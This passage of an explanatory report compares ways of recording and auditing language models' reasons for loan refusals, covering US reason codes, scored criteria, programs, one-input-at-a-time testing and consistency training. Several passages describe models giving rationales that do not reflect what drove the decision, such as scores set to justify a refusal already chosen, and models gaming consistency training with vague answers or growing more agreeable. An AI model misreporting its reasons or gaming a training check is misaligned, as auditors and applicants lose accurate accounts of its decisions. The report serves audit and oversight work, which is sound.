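Counting reasons would be easier if models recorded them in a fixed form from the start. The lender could ask each model for codes from a list, a table of scores, or a program that computes the decision. It could also stop asking for reasons and instead record how the decision changes when someone alters the application.

### Reason codes

Lenders in the United States had to explain refusals long before they used language models. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to notify a refused applicant in writing. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the provision that lets lenders either state specific reasons in the notice or tell the applicant that she has a right to them if she asks within 60 days. Under section 1002.9(b), the reasons must be specific and include the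 principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal standards or say that the applicant's score was too low.

One of the sample notices from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, has a checklist with entries such as "Length of employment" and "Excessive obligations in relation to income", plus a line for other reasons. For the courier who wants a van, Model A's rationale would fit both of these entries and Model B's only the first. The lender could quickly compare the two refusals and count how often each entry was used in a year. But the entries leave out the limits that the models applied, so a model that requires two years of accounts and one that requires 18 months would both mark the same entry for the courier.

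The codes also depend on how the lender selects them. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary, accepts several methods for lenders that use a points-based scorecard. One is to compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and report the largest shortfalls. Another uses the average for all applicants. Suppose the courier gets 10 points for trading history and 20 for existing debts:

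| | Trading history | Existing debts |
|---|---|---|
| Courier's points | 10 | 20 |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 25 | 30 |
| Shortfall | 15 | 10 |
| Average of all applicants | 28 | 45 |
| Shortfall | 18 | 25 |

For the same scorecard and applicant, the first method puts her trading history at the top and the second puts her debts there. Both methods start from points that determined the score. A language model has no such points, so if it picks its own code, that code is also generated text.

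Under CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), lenders that use AI could not rely on the checklist if its entries did not accurately and specifically identify their reasons. A passage of CFPB guidance reproduced by Compliance Alliance applies this duty to give accurate and specific reasons even to factors that would surprise the applicant. However, CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that on 12 May 2025 the agency withdrew this circular and an earlier one on complex algorithms.

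The regulation still requires US lenders to give specific reasons, though in 2026 they have less official guidance on how to do so when a model makes the decision. The CFPB's amendments to the regulation, effective 21 July 2026, concern other matters: policies that look neutral but disadvantage a protected group, statements that discourage applicants, and special credit programmes. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists the same three areas as the core changes.

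Regulators will also have less to compare. According to Mondaq's *CFPB Issues Final Section 1071 Rule on Small Business Lending Data Collection*, the 2023 version of the rule would have made lenders report why they denied small-business loans, but the final rule drops that requirement.

### Scored criteria

A table of scores can show how much each reason counted. Jansen and Pehlke (2025), in *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes*, have language models fill in an established decision form called Question–Option–Criteria (QOC). The models list the options and the criteria for judging them, give each criterion a weight, and score each option on each criterion. Ordinary software can then add up the results:

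total for an option = Σ (weight of criterion × option's score on it)

The option with the highest total wins. A lender could adapt this by scoring each application out of 10 and refusing any below 6. These scores for the courier are invented:

| Criterion | Weight | Model A's score | Model B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affordability | 0.5 | 3 | 7 |
| Trading history | 0.3 | 5 | 2 |
| Payment record | 0.2 | 8 | 7 |
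| **Total** | | **4.6** | **5.5** |

Both models refuse, but Model A gives its lowest score for affordability and Model B for trading history. If Model B's score for trading history rose from 2 to 4, the total would be 6.1 and the courier would get her van. This comparison works only if both models use the same criteria and a 7 represents the same level in both. A weighted sum also can't express a strict requirement, such as a two-year minimum, because high scores on other criteria can make up for failing it.

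Jansen and Pehlke tested the form on 102 investment proposals to an online organisation whose members vote on how to spend its money. The members had approved 70 of them. Using the same procedure, a small open-weight model called OSS-20b approved 97 and GPT-5 approved 27. The form didn't make the models' judgments alike. The published results compare only the decisions, not the criteria or scores behind them.

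The paper favours the stricter models, based on a penalty of 1 for each proposal that the members approved and the model rejected, and 10 for each one that the members rejected and the model approved. GPT-5 had the lowest total penalty, 76. But a program that rejected everything would have totalled only 70, so GPT-5's low total is weak evidence of good judgment.

*LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (Pehlke and Jansen, 2025), a companion paper, uses more elaborate structures. In one, a model lists the factors in a situation and rates how strongly each affects every other, from 0 to 3, with a plus or minus sign. In others, the model fills in the payoffs of a game and conventional code computes the best strategies. Anyone can check the code's calculations, but the entries still come from the model.

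Those entries varied a lot. Over 100 runs on the same logistics problem, the model's factors matched an average of 55.5% of the 26 factors in a human study, and Jansen and Pehlke report that individual runs ranged from 23.1% to 80.8%. But when a different model graded each analysis out of 100, every run scored between 77 and 98. An analysis can evidently look complete whatever factors it contains, and tables from two models may differ no more than two tables from the same model.

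Neither paper claims to reveal the model's own reasoning. Jansen and Pehlke acknowledge that their method still depends on the opaque process underneath.

### Programs and formal proofs

If a model writes a program and a computer runs it to get the answer, the record helps to produce the decision. For the courier, Model B might write:

> Refuse if the accounts cover fewer than 24 months.
> Refuse if total loan repayments exceed 35% of average income.
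> Otherwise approve.

The courier has 14 months of accounts and her repayments would take 28% of her income, so the program's first line rejects her application. An auditor can change 14 to 24 and see that the program then approves it. If Model A also writes a program, the lender can run both on last year's 10,000 applications and list every case where their decisions differ, even though one program is three lines long and the other three hundred.

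*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) splits the work between a model, which translates the question into a mixture of ordinary language and code, and a conventional solver, which computes the answer. The solver's work is faithful by construction, but how the model produces the translation remains opaque.

At the housing office, that gap could hide the real reason for a ranking. Suppose the model writes a program that ranks repairs by urgency, then enters 9 for the leak and 4 for the lift. The program will correctly put the leak first. But if the model always gives the first request in the list a 9, the ranking still depends on the order of the list. The program doesn't show this, so the auditor has to find out how the model chose the numbers.

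A formal proof works similarly. The model writes the lender's rules and the application's facts in a logical language, and a proof checker confirms that the refusal follows from them. Software can list the rules and facts each proof used, so two proofs are easy to compare. But the checker can't check whether the facts are true, whether the model translated the lender's policy correctly, or whether it generated the proof only after reaching a refusal. Many policies also contain phrases like "reasonable prospects" that nobody has turned into exact rules, so a complete formal record would require the lender to define exactly what it now leaves to judgment.

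A program can also describe decisions it didn't make. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest asking a model for an executable rule that describes its own behaviour and testing the rule on real cases. If Model B's three lines reproduce 9,400 of its 10,000 decisions, the description is 94% accurate. The lender can test the description as a whole this way, but can't tell whether the model follows those three lines internally. A model that is biased against young applicants might refuse nearly the same people as one that requires two years of accounts.

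### Changing one input at a time

The lender can also compare the models without asking for reasons at all. It takes the courier's application, changes one fact, runs each version 100 times through each model, and counts the refusals. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Version of the application | Model A refuses | Model B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| Accounts cover 24 months instead of 14 | 93 | 21 |
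| No existing car loan | 18 | 91 |
| No missed card payment | 95 | 60 |

Model A responds mainly to the car loan. Model B responds mainly to the length of the accounts, but also to the missed payment, which its rationale mentioned but discounted. Paying off the loan or waiting, the steps suggested to the courier in the two rationales, would therefore probably work. Differences of one to three refusals could easily be due to chance, but the larger ones could not.

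Both models receive the same change, and both results are measured in refusals out of 100, so the lender can compare them without reading any rationales. It doesn't need to divide a text into steps, match different wordings or correct for a judge's mistakes. The comparison can also include a model whose provider shows only summaries, or one that writes no reasoning.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, made a comparison of this kind with 20 models that had to choose between two gambles. They varied the order of the gambles, whether the amounts were gains or losses, and whether the model saw probabilities or a list of past results. For order, they measure consistency as

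1 − average of (highest choice rate − lowest choice rate)

If a model picks a gamble 90% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, its consistency on that pair is 0.5. Among the leading models, order had almost no effect on those trained for reasoning, while ordinary chat models often changed their choice.

The table for one courier takes 800 runs. Like any rerun, it shows how the models tend to behave, not what happened on the day of the refusal. It also doesn't explain the pattern. Model B may be applying a two-year rule, or it may treat the income as more predictable when there are more months of data. Testing 23 months and then 24 would help distinguish these explanations.

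Changing one input at a time can also miss a cause when another cause is enough to produce the same result. Suppose a third model refuses anyone who has a short trading history or a missed payment. The courier has both, so correcting only one leaves the refusal in place, and the table would show no effect for either. The lender has to test combinations of inputs to detect this. Three inputs with two values each give 8 combinations, and ten give 1,024.

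The altered application must also be consistent. If the lender deletes the car loan but leaves the monthly payments in the bank statements, a model may refuse the application because the file looks suspicious.

### A neat form can still be wrong

If Model B behaves as in the invented table and reports only "Length of employment", its code leaves out the missed payment. An auditor with only the form would have no reason to test the payment's effect, whereas the free text at least mentioned the payment.

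A fixed list also excludes any reason it doesn't name, as the housing office's list did. If the cue in a test were a manager's remark that no code covers, the acknowledgement rate would be zero, even for a model that would have acknowledged the remark in prose. An "other" line lets the model give unlisted reasons, but those answers are free text again.

Scores can mislead in the same way. A model that is already going to refuse can assign scores low enough to bring the total below 6. The arithmetic will be correct, but the weights will make the decision look more deliberate than it was.

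### Forms and explanations can change the answer

A required format can also make answers worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that strict formats reduced accuracy on several reasoning tasks, though they sometimes helped with classification. One cause was that GPT-3.5 Turbo, when it had to use a structured data format on one task, put the answer before the reasoning, so it had no written working to draw on when it answered.

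The company .txt, which makes software for structured output, disputed the general conclusion and reported better results with structure after improving the prompts. It has a commercial interest in that result, but it is right that poor results from a badly designed form aren't evidence against all forms. The lender should put the reasons before the decision in the form, or let the model think freely first and fill in the form afterwards. The second option produces two records, which may not match.

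Even a request for one sentence of explanation can affect the decision. Ge and colleagues asked their models for a choice alone, a choice with one brief sentence, or a choice with a brief mathematical explanation. Each model answered 324 questions ten times, or 1,080 answers for each style of request. The questions came from three pairs of gambles. In one, a model could choose a 33% chance of 100 or a 34% chance of 96, with expected payoffs of

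0.33 × 100 = 33 and 0.34 × 96 = 32.64

The researchers compared each model with an ideal agent that always takes the higher expected payoff. Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most models closer to this agent than asking for no explanation, but asking for mathematics often moved them further away again. The effect was larger for chat models, and more than half of the reasoning models hardly changed. Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, moved away from the ideal agent with either kind of explanation.

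Three pairs of gambles are a narrow basis for conclusions about loans. Ge and colleagues also didn't control whether the model explained before or after choosing, so the explanation, or just the request for one, may have changed the choice. Either way, if an auditor asks for explanations and the lender doesn't, the model may make different decisions in the audit than in actual lending. The lender could avoid this by requesting the explanation separately after each decision, but the model would then generate it with its answer already in the input.

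### Training reasons to predict behaviour

Pres and colleagues want developers to train models so that their stated reasons and their behaviour match. They call this self-consistency, although it has little to do with the voting method of the same name. Training usually scores each answer by itself. They propose to score related answers together with a function φ, which in the simplest case is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't:

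new objective = usual objective + λ × average of φ

The number λ is the weight given to consistency. The procedure for a chain of thought resembles the input table above. If Model A writes that the car loan was decisive, the developer removes the loan and runs the application again. If Model A still rejects the application, φ is −1. Training can then change what the model writes, how it decides, or both. The housing model could learn to state that it takes the first request, or it could learn to stop choosing that way, and an auditor would welcome either change.

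The support for this is indirect. Pres and colleagues set out a position and report no new experiments. They cite Turpin and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning helped models mention biases they had picked up in reinforcement learning, and Damani and colleagues (2026), who trained models to state confidence levels that reflect how often they are right. These results suggest that developers can train some kinds of self-report to be more accurate, but they don't show that the reasons a model gives for an ordinary loan decision would become reliable. Pres and colleagues also cite a contrary result from Africa and Mani (2026), who found that consistency training can make models more inclined to agree with users.

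Some models might pass the test without becoming informative. Pres and colleagues warn of overly cautious answers that avoid contradiction. For example, a model could write that it weighed everything and that no single factor was decisive. Removing the car loan can't contradict that sentence, whether or not the decision changes. The usual objective would also have to reward specific reasons. Pres and colleagues also acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee honesty, because a model could be consistent and still pursue a harmful aim.

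### Training a model to reason in criteria

*What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?* (Jansen, 2026) builds the QOC form into the reasoning. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B filled in the form for invented decision tasks and wrote answers based on it. Jansen then fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen3.5 on these examples, with the completed form in place of the usual thinking text, and tested them on 100 questions. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, chose between each fine-tuned model's answer and that of the original model of the same size.

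| Parameters | Questions with every calculation right | Trained model's answer preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 2 of 100 | 98 of 100 |
| 2 billion | 15 | 87 |
| 4 billion | 65 | 82 |
| 9 billion | 87 | 79 |
| 27 billion | 95 | 61 |

Jansen concludes that developers can deliberately change how a model thinks and that doing so can improve its answers, but the table supports a weaker claim. By the judge's preferences, the smallest model improved the most, yet it got about 96% of its option totals wrong, so correct use of the form can't explain its improvement. It had learned from a model more than thirty times its size and may have picked up better ways of writing answers. The largest model is the fairest test of the form because it learned from examples that its own untrained version had produced. The judge preferred its answers 61 times out of 100. Chance wouldn't easily explain that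 result, but with so few questions the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 71%.

Jansen also can't answer the question in his study's title, because he compared his models only with untrained ones. He would also have needed models trained on ordinary chains of thought from the same teacher for the same tasks.

Jansen has a stake in the result. He co-wrote both 2025 papers that promote standard processes of this kind, and here he also designed the training, chose the judge and assembled the questions, picking them from areas he considered well suited to QOC. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and he points out that he tested only one family of models on synthetic tasks. But nobody independent has repeated the work, and no human readers compared the answers.

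For an auditor, the calculations matter more than the preferences. Jansen calls a response internally consistent if the model multiplied and added correctly and recommended the option with the highest total. By this measure, the largest model's recommendation agreed with its own table in 95 of 100 cases. The test didn't cover where the weights and scores came from. Jansen could have changed one score in the middle of the reasoning and let the model continue, to see whether the recommendation followed the new total.
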